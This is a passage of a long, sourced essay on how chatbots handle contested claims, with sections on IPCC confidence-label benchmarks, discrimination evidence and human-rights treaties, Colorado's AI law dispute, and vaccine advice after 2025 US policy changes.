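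Grok told a reporter that the change followed xAI's efforts to make it "politically neutral". This explanation is plausible, but a chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence, and xAI did not comment. The shift was not a general denial of climate science. In Earth Hero's informal test, Grok began by attributing climate change to "both natural and human-induced factors", whereas Gemini immediately named human activity as the main cause. When asked specifically about primary causes, all seven chatbots named greenhouse gases and fossil fuels. Hausfather also later found that Grok was accurate on climate.

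Models can also express more certainty than the experts do. Tenzin Tamang, a researcher at City University of Hong Kong, asked OpenAI's GPT models how confident they were in statements about climate impacts from the IPCC's 2023 Synthesis Report. His paper, *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts*, reports that the models generally gave higher confidence than the IPCC had. The gap grew when he asked them to answer as a climate scientist. His doctoral thesis, *CLIMATE IN THE MACHINE* (2025), describes the result as an exaggeration of climate impacts. But a model that raises a finding from "medium" to "high" confidence overstates how well researchers have established it, without necessarily predicting more damage.

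To measure the size of such errors, Lacombe and colleagues collected 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's sixth assessment, each with its official confidence label. They hid the labels on a random 300 and asked models to choose between "low", "medium", "high" and "very high". Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and three educated people without climate expertise managed 36.2%. The team measured overconfidence by numbering the labels from 0 to 3 and comparing the models' average with the IPCC's.

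| Model | Correct labels | Average overconfidence, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 0.28 |
| OpenAI o3 | 40.7% | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.2% | 0.44 |

GPT-4o's average of 0.28 is what it would score by rating 28 of every 100 statements one level too high and the rest correctly. The models overrated mainly the statements the IPCC had marked "low" or "medium" confidence, where caution matters most. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, more time to reason made it more overconfident. *LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar test of other models, in which the best result was 51.33%.

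Web search nearly solved the problem, though the test probably overstates how much search helps. The test sentences come from public reports that print the confidence label beside each one, so a model that finds the right page can copy the answer. When a user asks about something the IPCC hasn't graded, the model would have to judge for itself. Still, a good answer to many climate questions requires copying the label. All these models are now old, so their exact scores are a poor guide to current models, but the test remains a good way to check them.

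Part of the overstatement may begin in the sources. Pielke describes a preprint by Galiani and colleagues, who used three AI models to compare the IPCC's technical summaries with its summaries for policymakers, and the policymakers' summaries with newspaper articles. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores mean more emphasis on the severe end of a range, the policymakers' summaries scored about 0.1 to 0.3 in each of the six assessments. Newspapers added a little more. The shift is small, and the language models that scored it are imperfect judges of IPCC statements. Others think the IPCC understates climate impacts. Skeptical Science's *Has the IPCC overestimated climate change impacts?* cites early projections of sea-level rise that proved too low.

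Both could be true, since a summary can overemphasise the top of a range that was itself too low. A chatbot that draws on summaries and news stories has no easy way to correct for either error. When asked about future sea level, it can at least give the full range, name the emissions path and state the IPCC's confidence in the result. Users who fear the worst and users who doubt the whole subject can then see how much the experts claim to know.

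## Whether agreement on discrimination is like agreement in science

Answers about climate change combine findings that researchers have tested with goals that governments have chosen. Answers about discrimination do the same, but the goal is so widely shared that the combination is harder to notice. For example, the sentence "Employers reject Black applicants because of unconscious bias, which is unjust, so companies need diversity programmes" covers whether discrimination occurs, what explains it, whether it is wrong and what to do about it. Researchers have good evidence that discrimination occurs and weaker evidence about why. Nearly all states have agreed that it is wrong but agree much less about remedies.

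### What matched applications show

Ordinary hiring figures can't show whether employers discriminate, because applicants also differ in schooling, experience and the jobs they apply for. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing applicants and assigning their names at random. If employers respond less often to one set of names, the names must be the reason.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) describes one of the largest experiments of this kind. The researchers sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the biggest American companies. They chose vacancies across the country for each company and sent most vacancies eight applications, half with distinctively Black names and half with distinctively white ones. Then they counted how many applicants the employer contacted within 30 days.

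Employers contacted about 25% of the applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The 20% of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The claim that employers discriminate against Black applicants is therefore true on average but not of every employer.

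The results were different for other groups. Men and women had similar contact rates overall because companies that favoured men roughly offset those that favoured women. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary of the same experiment, reports no statistically significant difference for applicants who listed an LGBTQ+ club, a political club or gender-neutral pronouns. That doesn't prove such discrimination is absent. In an experiment András Tilcsik published in 2011, mentioning a gay student group cut men's callback rate from 11.5% to 7.2%.

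Estimates of the racial gap vary too. In 2017, Lincoln Quillian and colleagues combined 24 American field experiments and found that white applicants received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants, with no sign of a decline since 1989. Kline and colleagues found a gap of about 9% in their experiment. The difference may be due to the kinds of employer studied, since very large companies often have formal hiring procedures. Both figures come from sound research, but a chatbot could make the problem look large or small by citing only one.

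These experiments measure only an employer's first response, so they can't show who gets hired or at what pay. Some distinctively Black names may also suggest a poorer background, so part of the gap may be a response to class. The economist James Heckman has objected that real applicants may avoid employers who discriminate, so the average gap could overstate the discrimination they encounter. These are good reasons to doubt any single figure for the harm, but they don't change the finding that employers respond differently to matched applications.

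### What explains the gaps between groups

An experiment can show that a name changed the response without showing what the recruiter was thinking. Some recruiters may dislike Black applicants, while others may use race to guess at qualities the application doesn't reveal, which economists call "statistical discrimination". American law forbids both. Kline and colleagues found smaller racial gaps at companies with more centralised recruiting, which suggests that procedures matter, though such companies may differ in other ways.

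Unconscious bias is the best-known explanation for discrimination, and one of the concepts that Executive Order 14319 lists under DEI. Psychologists usually measure it with the Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998. Participants use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. Someone who sorts faster when Black faces share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones is scored as preferring white people.

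Psychologists disagree about how well these scores predict behaviour, and the estimates have fallen over time. In 2009 Greenwald and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.24 between scores and behaviour towards Black people. Frederick Oswald and colleagues, critics of the test, put it at about 0.15 in 2013. In 2019 Benedek Kurdi and colleagues reviewed 217 research reports on various groups and found about 0.10. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores account for roughly 6%, 2% and 1% of the variation in behaviour. Also in 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues analysed 492 studies that had tried to change people's implicit associations and found no evidence that changing the scores changed behaviour.

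Greenwald and other defenders of the test reply that small effects add up when they touch millions of people, or the same person many times. This is a fair point about society as a whole, but a test this weak can't identify which recruiters will discriminate, and it doesn't establish that unconscious bias produces the gap in callbacks.

Gaps in pay are even harder to explain. Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn found that American women earned about 21% less per hour than men in 2010, and about 8% less when they compared people with similar education, experience, occupations and industries. So it is false that women earn 79 cents on the dollar for the same work. The remaining 8% could overstate discrimination because the data omit something relevant, such as willingness to work unsocial hours. It could also understate it, because employers may have kept women out of better-paid occupations, and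 adjusting for occupation removes that effect from the estimate.

Research on race has the same problem. In 1996 Derek Neal and William Johnson found that differences in test scores from before people started work explained about three-quarters of the wage gap between young Black and white men. Some readers take this as evidence that employers are mostly fair. Others ask why the scores differed, and point to poorer schools and segregated housing. Both can be right, because an employer may treat today's applicants equally in a society where earlier discrimination still affects who is qualified. Researchers still dispute how much of the present gap each cause explains.

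### A norm that nearly every state has accepted

None of this evidence would show that discrimination is wrong, so an answer that says it is wrong usually relies on human-rights norms. Article 2 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the same rights "without distinction of any kind", such as race, colour, sex, language, religion or political opinion. Article 7 guarantees equality before the law and equal protection against discrimination.

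The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not a treaty, and much of Africa and Asia, still under colonial rule, had no vote when it was adopted in 1948. Eight states abstained, including Saudi Arabia and South Africa, which was then introducing apartheid. The later treaties are better evidence of agreement because newly independent states could join them and often helped to write them. The 1965 convention against racial discrimination and the 1979 convention on discrimination against women have each been joined by more than 180 states.

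A government can join a treaty without accepting all of it by attaching reservations, which exclude or limit particular duties. When the United States ratified the racial convention in 1994, it refused any duty to restrict free speech, although the convention requires states to outlaw the spreading of racist ideas. The country signed the women's convention in 1980 but has never ratified it. Saudi Arabia joined the women's convention in 2000 on the condition that Islamic law would prevail wherever the two conflict. Several European governments objected that such a general reservation defeated the treaty's purpose.

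Reservations weaken the women's convention more than the convention on racial discrimination. Hardly any government claims a right to discriminate by race, even when it does so in practice, but many have openly entered reservations to the parts of the women's convention that deal with marriage, family law or nationality. The statement "There is a worldwide consensus against discrimination" therefore describes the norm on race well but exaggerates the agreement on sex.

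### Whether moral agreement is evidence

Agreement among scientists is evidence because they would probably have agreed on something else if the facts had been different. If thermometers around the world had shown cooling, climate scientists would not have agreed that the planet was warming. A government's signature on a convention is weaker evidence, because the government may have signed to gain trade, aid or a better reputation, and those motives would be just as strong if the convention's norm were mistaken. By Goldman's test for experts, a signature given for such reasons adds no evidence that the norm is true.

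Outsiders can also check scientists' record. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse happens when astronomers predicted it would. There is no similar way to find out which moral authorities have usually been right. The thinkers behind the declaration also did not claim to have settled the theory. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who contributed to a UNESCO inquiry into human rights in 1947, said that participants agreed about the rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

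The treaties therefore show a shared commitment, which matters in practice because citizens and other governments can hold a state to what it signed. But they don't show that the commitment is correct. Rawls, who built his theory on such shared terms, left that question to each citizen.

Some philosophers nevertheless think moral agreement is evidence. Michael Huemer argues that over several centuries, societies with very different traditions have moved away from slavery, conquest and the legal subordination of women. He thinks the best explanation is that people have gradually recognised moral truths. On this view, Maritain's remark strengthens the case, because Catholics, Confucians and Marxists who reach the same norm for different reasons are like independent witnesses.

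Elizabeth Anderson, who defends deference to scientific consensus, argues that people can also learn from trying out moral principles in practice, as they did with the abolition of slavery. Many defenders of slavery predicted that freed people would not support themselves or live peacefully. Emancipation tested these empirical predictions and proved them wrong. This removed one of the main excuses for slavery, although someone who didn't care about the enslaved could still have defended it.

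Sceptics reply that trade, empire and imitation also spread ideas, whether or not the ideas are true. Sharon Street adds that evolution shaped people's basic moral attitudes because those attitudes helped them survive and reproduce, so even universal agreement might be weak evidence of moral truth. Huemer answers that evolution would favour loyalty to one's own group, so it poorly explains a trend towards treating outsiders as equals.

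Huemer's answer is somewhat persuasive. Many people accepted the norm against racial discrimination even though they stood to lose by it, which makes self-interest a less convincing explanation. But this is weaker evidence than climate scientists have, because nobody can rerun history or agree on a measurement that would settle the question. A chatbot can state as fact that nearly all countries have committed to oppose racial discrimination. The claim that racial discrimination is wrong is a value judgement, supported by very wide agreement and good arguments but not by scientific proof.

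### Where the agreement thins

The agreement is weakest where equality conflicts with religious law or with older ideas about the family. More than 60 countries still punish consensual sex between people of the same sex, while fewer than 50 allow same-sex couples to marry. No global human-rights treaty lists sexual orientation among its general grounds of discrimination. The UN committee that monitors civil and political rights decided in 1994, in a case against Australia, that the word "sex" covers sexual orientation, but many governments reject that reading. In 2016 the UN Human Rights Council voted 23 to 18, with 6 abstentions, to appoint an expert on violence and discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity.

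People disagree about what equality requires on gender identity, even in countries with strong equality laws. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 means biological sex, but the Act still protects transgender people from discrimination because of gender reassignment. Someone can therefore oppose firing people for being transgender and still support women's services that exclude transgender women.

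People who all say they believe in equality disagree about special measures, such as quotas or preferences for disadvantaged groups. The UN convention on racial discrimination permits these measures as long as they end once they have achieved their purpose, and in some circumstances requires them. India's constitution allows the state to reserve public jobs and university places for disadvantaged castes, while American courts now allow much less.

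### American law since 2020

No major American party proposes to legalise racial discrimination in hiring, but Americans have disagreed sharply over what their civil-rights laws mean. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this ban protects gay and transgender workers. The majority reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, treats the two differently because of sex. The dissenters argued that nobody in 1964 would have understood the law that way.

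In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it". Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that ignoring race in an unequal society would preserve the inequality. Both appealed to equal protection. In 2025 the justices ruled unanimously, in a heterosexual woman's case against her employer, that members of majority groups do not need stronger evidence than anyone else to prove discrimination.

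Researchers can partly measure the effects of affirmative action. Zachary Bleemer found that after California banned racial preferences at its public universities, Black and Hispanic applicants moved to less selective campuses and fewer of them completed degrees. He also found that their average earnings later fell, mainly among Hispanic applicants. These findings are evidence against the "mismatch" theory that preferences harm students by placing them on courses that are too demanding. They don't settle whether the benefit justifies treating other applicants less favourably because of their race.

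Another dispute concerns liability for unequal effects, which American lawyers call "disparate impact". Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1971, an employer may be liable for a rule that looks neutral but excludes more people of one race, unless the rule is related to the job. Congress wrote the principle into Title VII in 1991. Supporters say it catches unnecessary barriers that nobody admits intending. Critics say it pressures employers to balance their workforces by race. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the statute remains in force and workers can still sue.

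Regulators have often started with the four-fifths rule, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, the contact rate for Black names was about 92% of the rate for white names, so the average gap would pass. But rejecting even one applicant because of race is unlawful. A test for unequal effects and a test for unequal treatment can produce different results for the same employer.

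### How models respond to limits on rights

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots' answers about limiting human rights differ between languages. The answers would be much the same if chatbots simply reported a human-rights consensus. The team had GPT-4.1 write 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right for the sake of some other aim. The scenarios covered 24 articles of the Universal Declaration, with mild and severe versions for each right, set in normal times, civil unrest or a natural disaster. Machine translation into seven other languages brought the total to 1,152.

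The researchers asked eleven models from American, Chinese and French developers whether each action was acceptable. GPT-4.1 then graded the answers from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement). Support for limits was lowest in English and Spanish, somewhat higher in Romanian, Zulu, Arabic and Russian, and highest in Chinese and Hindi. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, scored 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

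Samway and colleagues repeated the test in four languages with scenarios based on the European Convention on Human Rights. These are the average scores for all eleven models and for five of them:

| Model | English | Chinese | Romanian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 2.85 | 3.39 | 3.00 | 3.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.07 | 2.55 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.17 | 2.78 | 2.29 | 2.23 |
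| GPT-4o | 2.82 | 3.18 | 2.87 | 3.07 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 3.04 | 3.43 | 3.26 | 3.35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.85 | 4.32 | 3.35 | 3.49 |

Every model, including those from American companies, scored higher in Chinese than in English. The training text in each language may explain some of this, but so may the translations. In one published Chinese example, "without power", describing a region after a hurricane, is translated as "without authority". The team checked the translations by converting them back into English, which can hide this kind of error.

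A high score also doesn't necessarily depart from the human-rights consensus, because the Universal Declaration allows limits that protect other people's rights or public order. The mild scenario for freedom from slavery describes three months of compulsory, paid community service, which a reasonable person could support. Freedom from torture and equal recognition under the law were among the rights the models protected most. The main treaty on civil and political rights forbids states to suspend either, even in an emergency. The models accepted limits on property, movement and education more readily.

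The human raters did not agree on an answer to compare the models with. Four graduate students rated 20 of the scenarios, and their individual averages ranged from 2.10 to 3.60. System prompts changed the models' ratings even more. Gemma 3 27B was one of the models that endorsed limits least by default, but it endorsed nearly all of them when a system prompt told it to defend government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only 2.4 in English under the same prompt, though the prompt had more effect in other languages.

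All these models are now old, and the study left out Article 2, the declaration's general ban on discrimination. A 2025 study by Rafiya Javed and colleagues, cited by Samway and colleagues, comes closer to the subject. It found that models hedged at different rates depending on which group's rights they were asked about. This difference is harder to defend as a report of consensus, because the rights are supposed to be the same for everyone.

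### Colorado and the charge of "false results"

In the United States, the argument over whether anti-discrimination rules make AI less truthful has centred on Colorado. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems that influence important decisions, such as hiring and lending. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order claims that Colorado's ban "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

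For example, suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs. Sixty from group A and 40 from group B would do the work well, and an AI tool can identify them perfectly.

| Policy | Selected from A | Selected from B | Wrong decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select everyone qualified | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| Meet the four-fifths rule | 60 | 48 | 8 | 96% |
| Select equal numbers | 50 | 50 | 20 | 90% |

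The accurate tool selects B at two-thirds of A's rate, so it fails the four-fifths rule. To select equal numbers, the employer has to turn away ten qualified people from A and take ten unqualified people from B. If the tool labels the ten from B as qualified, its output is false.

Suppose instead that 50 people in each group would do the job well, but the tool learned from ratings by managers who undervalued people from B. It selects all 50 qualified people from A but only 35 from B, so it makes 15 mistakes. With a better measure of ability, the tool would also select the other 15, which would make it more accurate and the outcomes equal. Real employers rarely know which of these situations they are in because they see past ratings, not true ability.

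Both sides have tended to argue as if only one of the two situations existed. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing for 20 states and the District of Columbia, argued that AI outputs are not inherently neutral and that changes made to comply with anti-discrimination law do not reduce accuracy. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* also rejects the idea that removing bias makes a system less accurate. These arguments are right about the second situation but wrong about the first.

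The executive order leaves out the important word "unlawful" from Colorado's definition, which covered only unlawful differential treatment or impact. Under federal employment law, an employer can defend a test with unequal results by showing that it is related to the job and necessary, as long as no equally good alternative has less unequal results. The perfect tool in the first example would have a strong defence. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that Colorado's law did not expressly require companies to build ideological bias into their models.

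The better argument against the law concerns fear of liability. In its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the Justice Department predicts that companies would adjust their systems to remove disparities until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". Similarly, the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because it feared a lawsuit over the low number of Black candidates who qualified. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself racial discrimination. Colorado's law never took effect, so we don't know whether it would have led companies to do the same.

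xAI, the developer of Grok, sued Colorado in April 2026. According to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the law would force developers to distort their models so that they produce "progressive ideology instead of the truth". The company objects in particular to an exemption for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". In the statute those words follow a phrase about expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants, so the exemption covers who is invited to apply and is narrower than xAI suggests. The law also concerned decisions about individuals. It would have applied to Grok when an employer used it to screen CVs, but hardly to Grok's answer when someone asks whether employers discriminate.

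The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on xAI's side within weeks, arguing that the law breached the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities while exempting some deliberate discrimination. Colorado then agreed to suspend enforcement, and in May its legislature replaced the law by large majorities. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new version drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Instead, people must be told when an automated decision-making system is involved, and those turned down can correct false data and ask for a human review (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Existing laws against discrimination still apply.

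The federal campaign continued after the repeal. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement in response to Trump's order. The FTC (2026) argued that companies could be deceiving customers if they distort AI outputs for undisclosed ideological aims, and that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The state attorneys general replied that only Congress or the courts can decide whether federal law overrides state law. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

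Colorado's replacement law takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the state for at least twelve more months to comply. The April court order also covers the new law, so Colorado can't yet enforce it. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction, and enforcement stays suspended until two weeks after the court rules on that request.

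## Public health advice when evidence changes or official bodies disagree

In public health, the body that reviews the evidence often also tells people what to do. For example, a doctor can vaccinate a toddler against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox with one combined injection or two separate ones. As a first dose, the combined injection causes about one extra fever-related seizure for every 2,300 to 2,600 children. These seizures frighten parents but very rarely do lasting harm. For 100,000 toddlers, the choice is between roughly 40 extra seizures and 100,000 extra injections. The figures don't show which is better, so a committee has to decide. Most parents hear only the committee's decision.

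The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S* describes how American experts made vaccine recommendations before 2025. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, helped the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) study who caught a disease and how safe and effective a vaccine was. The panel also considered what doctors and the public thought about using the vaccine. The statement "The CDC recommends this vaccine" therefore reflects a scientific review, a judgement about acceptable risk (the problem of inductive risk) and a government decision. A new government can change the judgement and the decision without any new evidence.

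### What the studies of vaccines and autism found

The fear that vaccines cause autism spread from a 1998 paper on 12 children by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues. The Lancet retracted the paper in 2010. Researchers have since tested the idea in cohort studies, which follow large groups of children and compare how often those with different vaccinations develop autism. In the table, a relative risk of 1 means no difference, and a figure below 1 means autism was diagnosed less often among the more vaccinated children. MMR is the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

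| Study | Children | Comparison | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues, 2002, Denmark | 537,303 | MMR or none | 0.92 (0.68–1.24) |
| Jain and colleagues, 2015, United States | 95,727, of whom 1,929 had an autistic older sibling | Two MMR doses or none by age 5, for those with an autistic sibling | 0.56 (0.31–1.01) |
| Hviid and colleagues, 2019, Denmark | 657,461 | MMR or none | 0.93 (0.85–1.02) |
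| Andersson and colleagues, 2025, Denmark | 1,224,176 | Each extra milligram of aluminium from vaccines, for all neurodevelopmental disorders studied | 0.93 (0.90–0.97) |

Figures below 1 don't show that vaccines protect against autism. Parents who notice early signs, or who already have an autistic child, may be less willing to vaccinate, which would lower the autism rate in the vaccinated group even if vaccines had no effect.

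A large study can put an upper limit on the size of an effect, though no study can prove that the effect is exactly zero. The upper limit in the 2019 study is a 2% increase in risk. Even if that were the true increase, MMR would account for only about 120 of the 6,517 autism diagnoses in the study. An effect of that size could not explain the rise in recorded autism among American eight-year-olds from 1 in 150 in 2000 to 1 in 31 in 2022.

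There is less evidence on some vaccines that babies receive before MMR. The aluminium study helps because several of those vaccines contain aluminium salts, which strengthen the immune response. But very few of the Danish children had received no aluminium, so the study mostly compared larger amounts with smaller ones. It would be accurate to tell a parent that large studies have looked for a link and found none, and that the evidence is strongest for MMR.

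### How American advice changed in 2025 and 2026

On November 19, 2025, the CDC replaced the text of its page on vaccines and autism. *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (Goodman, 2025) quotes the new text. According to that text, the statement that vaccines do not cause autism is "not an evidence-based claim" because research has not ruled out a link with the vaccines babies receive. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime vaccine critic, said he had ordered the change himself. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", stayed in place with an asterisk. KFF Health News reports that the accompanying note attributed the heading's retention to an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee vote had allowed Kennedy's nomination to proceed.

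The new wording has some basis, since researchers have not studied every infant vaccine as thoroughly as MMR. But if "evidence-based" required studies to rule out every possible effect, no claim that a medicine or food does not cause autism would be evidence-based. Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science Foundation, told Goodman that this kind of language is a common way to cast doubt on vaccines.

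Medical societies rejected the change. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) cited more than 40 studies covering 5.6 million people in seven countries. The Massachusetts governor's office publicly contradicted the federal government in *Governor Healey Condemns Federal Misinformation about Vaccines and Autism* (2025). In December the World Health Organization (WHO) published a review of 31 studies from the previous 15 years. Twenty had found no link between vaccines and autism. WHO's experts judged that the 11 that suggested a link had serious flaws, and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism.

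The dispute then spread to which vaccines children should get. On January 5, 2026, the CDC cut the number of diseases it recommends vaccinating all children against from 17 to 11 (AJMC, 2026). On March 16 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked the cut. He also set aside ACIP votes taken under Kennedy, including those to weaken the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns and on Covid-19 shots. Kennedy had replaced all 17 members of the panel, and Murphy found that Kennedy's choices broke a law requiring balanced committees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The government appealed only the part of the ruling that blocked 13 appointees. When the appeals court heard the case on October 6, some judges questioned whether Murphy had justified that part, and ACIP had not met since March.

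In August President Trump issued his own list by executive order, the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026). It recommends vaccination against 11 diseases for all children and leaves parents and doctors to decide together on others, including rotavirus and influenza. But according to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2026), the order can't legally change the CDC's schedule, because only the CDC's director can do that, after an open ACIP meeting. The AAP publishes a third set of recommendations, which includes several vaccines for routine use that the order does not, according to epocrates' *New executive order sets federal childhood vaccine recommendations* (2026).

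The August order relies on a consensus of its own, a set of vaccines that "all peer countries" recommend. That consensus is about policy, and countries can recommend different vaccines while accepting the same evidence. Denmark tests nearly all pregnant women for hepatitis B and vaccinates the babies of those infected, so it does not give every baby the vaccine. The same policy would carry more risk in a country where more women give birth untested. The order also openly states a value, "maximal parental choice", which a person can hold while accepting all the evidence that vaccines work.

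There is less support for the order's advice to split MMR into three injections once the separate products are available in the United States. No good evidence shows that splitting the vaccine makes vaccination safer, and children would wait longer for full protection. Seitz and Armour (2026) note in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that the order does not mention autism, although Trump publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism. More than a year of research under Kennedy had produced no evidence of a link.

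### What a chatbot should do with "official sources"

On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder notes that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. Official sources can still contradict a government. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that America.gov at first used federal records to reject claims that fraud decided the 2020 election, then declined to answer the same question a day later. The White House did not explain the change.

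A developer could have a chatbot follow the national agency, follow the weight of published evidence, or report the disagreement and the reasons for it. These policies would produce different answers to an American parent's questions.

| Question | Follow the agency | Follow published evidence | Report the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? | "Not ruled out", under the November 2025 wording | Large studies have found no link | Large studies have found no link; the CDC changed its wording on Kennedy's orders |
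| Should every newborn have the hepatitis B vaccine? | Depends on the date and on which federal document counts | Gives the likely benefits and side effects | The AAP recommends it for all; the August order does not |
| Which vaccines does a child need for school? | The CDC doesn't set the rules | No answer | The state's rules, with a note of any legal dispute |

One reason to follow a health agency is that someone is accountable for its advice. The agency can also take account of local disease rates and available products, and it may see hospital data before anyone publishes it. But a chatbot that followed the CDC on vaccines and autism would have changed its answer overnight in November 2025, although the studies had not changed. A chatbot that followed each country's agency would give people in different countries contradictory answers about the same vaccine. KRDO quotes Alycia Halladay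 of the Autism Science Foundation as saying that the CDC's own scientists had not vetted the new text and that authorities in Canada, Mexico, the UK and Europe still stood by the finding of no link. If officials would have posted the text whatever the studies showed, then by Goldman's test for experts it adds no evidence.

Other pages on the CDC's website can still be reliable. One researcher told The Transmitter that most of the agency's other pages on autism were accurate and helpful. A chatbot that rejected everything from the agency would leave out good information about symptoms and services, just as one that rejected every climate finding from the US Energy Department would leave out good temperature data.

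Following published evidence works better for empirical claims, but the model has to judge the quality of papers as well as count them. *What the CDC’s Vaccine Language Shift Reveals About Pseudoscience*, published on Céline Gounder's website, describes a report alleging a link between vaccines and autism that looked authoritative because it was long and full of numbers. The report contained no new data, didn't explain how its authors had chosen their studies, and cited many papers from journals with poor standards. A model that looked only for scientific language could easily give it too much weight. Even a model that judged the evidence perfectly couldn't derive a vaccination schedule from it alone, because a schedule also depends on cost and acceptable risk.

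Reporting the disagreement works well for questions about vaccine schedules, because the parent learns that the AAP and the White House disagree and why. For questions about vaccines and autism, it could create false balance. The sentence "The CDC says a link has not been ruled out, but WHO disagrees" is true, but it would leave many parents thinking that the evidence is evenly divided. An answer about autism has to begin with what the studies found and then explain why the CDC's wording differs.

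The best policy therefore depends on the kind of claim. A chatbot should follow published evidence on whether vaccines cause autism, report the disagreement over which vaccines to recommend, and cite the responsible authority on what the law requires. Telling it to use "official sources" is a poor substitute, because in October 2026 that could have meant the CDC, the White House's list, a state health department or a court ruling. The two parts of one CDC page also contradicted each other.

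The main objection is that developers and their models would be overruling public agencies. This objection is serious early in an outbreak, when there are few studies and a model has little evidence to weigh against official advice. But the Covid-19 pandemic showed the risk of repeating early official advice as settled science.

### Masks, school closures and the origin of the virus

In February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people to stop buying masks, saying that they were "NOT effective" for the general public and that hospitals would run short. Trials of masks against flu had been inconclusive, and researchers were only beginning to learn how often people without symptoms spread the new virus. Adams could have honestly given the same advice by saying that nobody knew how much masks helped and that nurses needed them more. In April the CDC advised people to wear cloth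 face coverings, and many felt that officials had misled them.

Some officials later overstated the case for masks. In September 2020 the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, told senators that a mask was more guaranteed to protect him than a vaccine. But Danish researchers advised about half of some 6,000 people to wear surgical masks outside the home, and 1.8% of that group became infected, compared with 2.1% of the others, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. A trial with more than 340,000 adults in Bangladesh found about 9% fewer symptomatic infections in villages that promoted masks, where 42% of people wore them properly, up from 13%.

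In 2023 a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concluded that wearing masks in the community probably made little or no difference to respiratory illness. Cochrane's editor-in-chief said the results were inconclusive after many people took the review as proof that masks don't work. Most of the trials tested the effect of promoting masks to people who often didn't wear them. Their results are useful to a government considering a mandate, but they are weaker evidence of how much a well-fitting mask protects someone who keeps it on. An AI answering a question about masks has to specify whether it means the effect of promoting them or of wearing them. Whether to require masks is a separate question about burdens and freedom.

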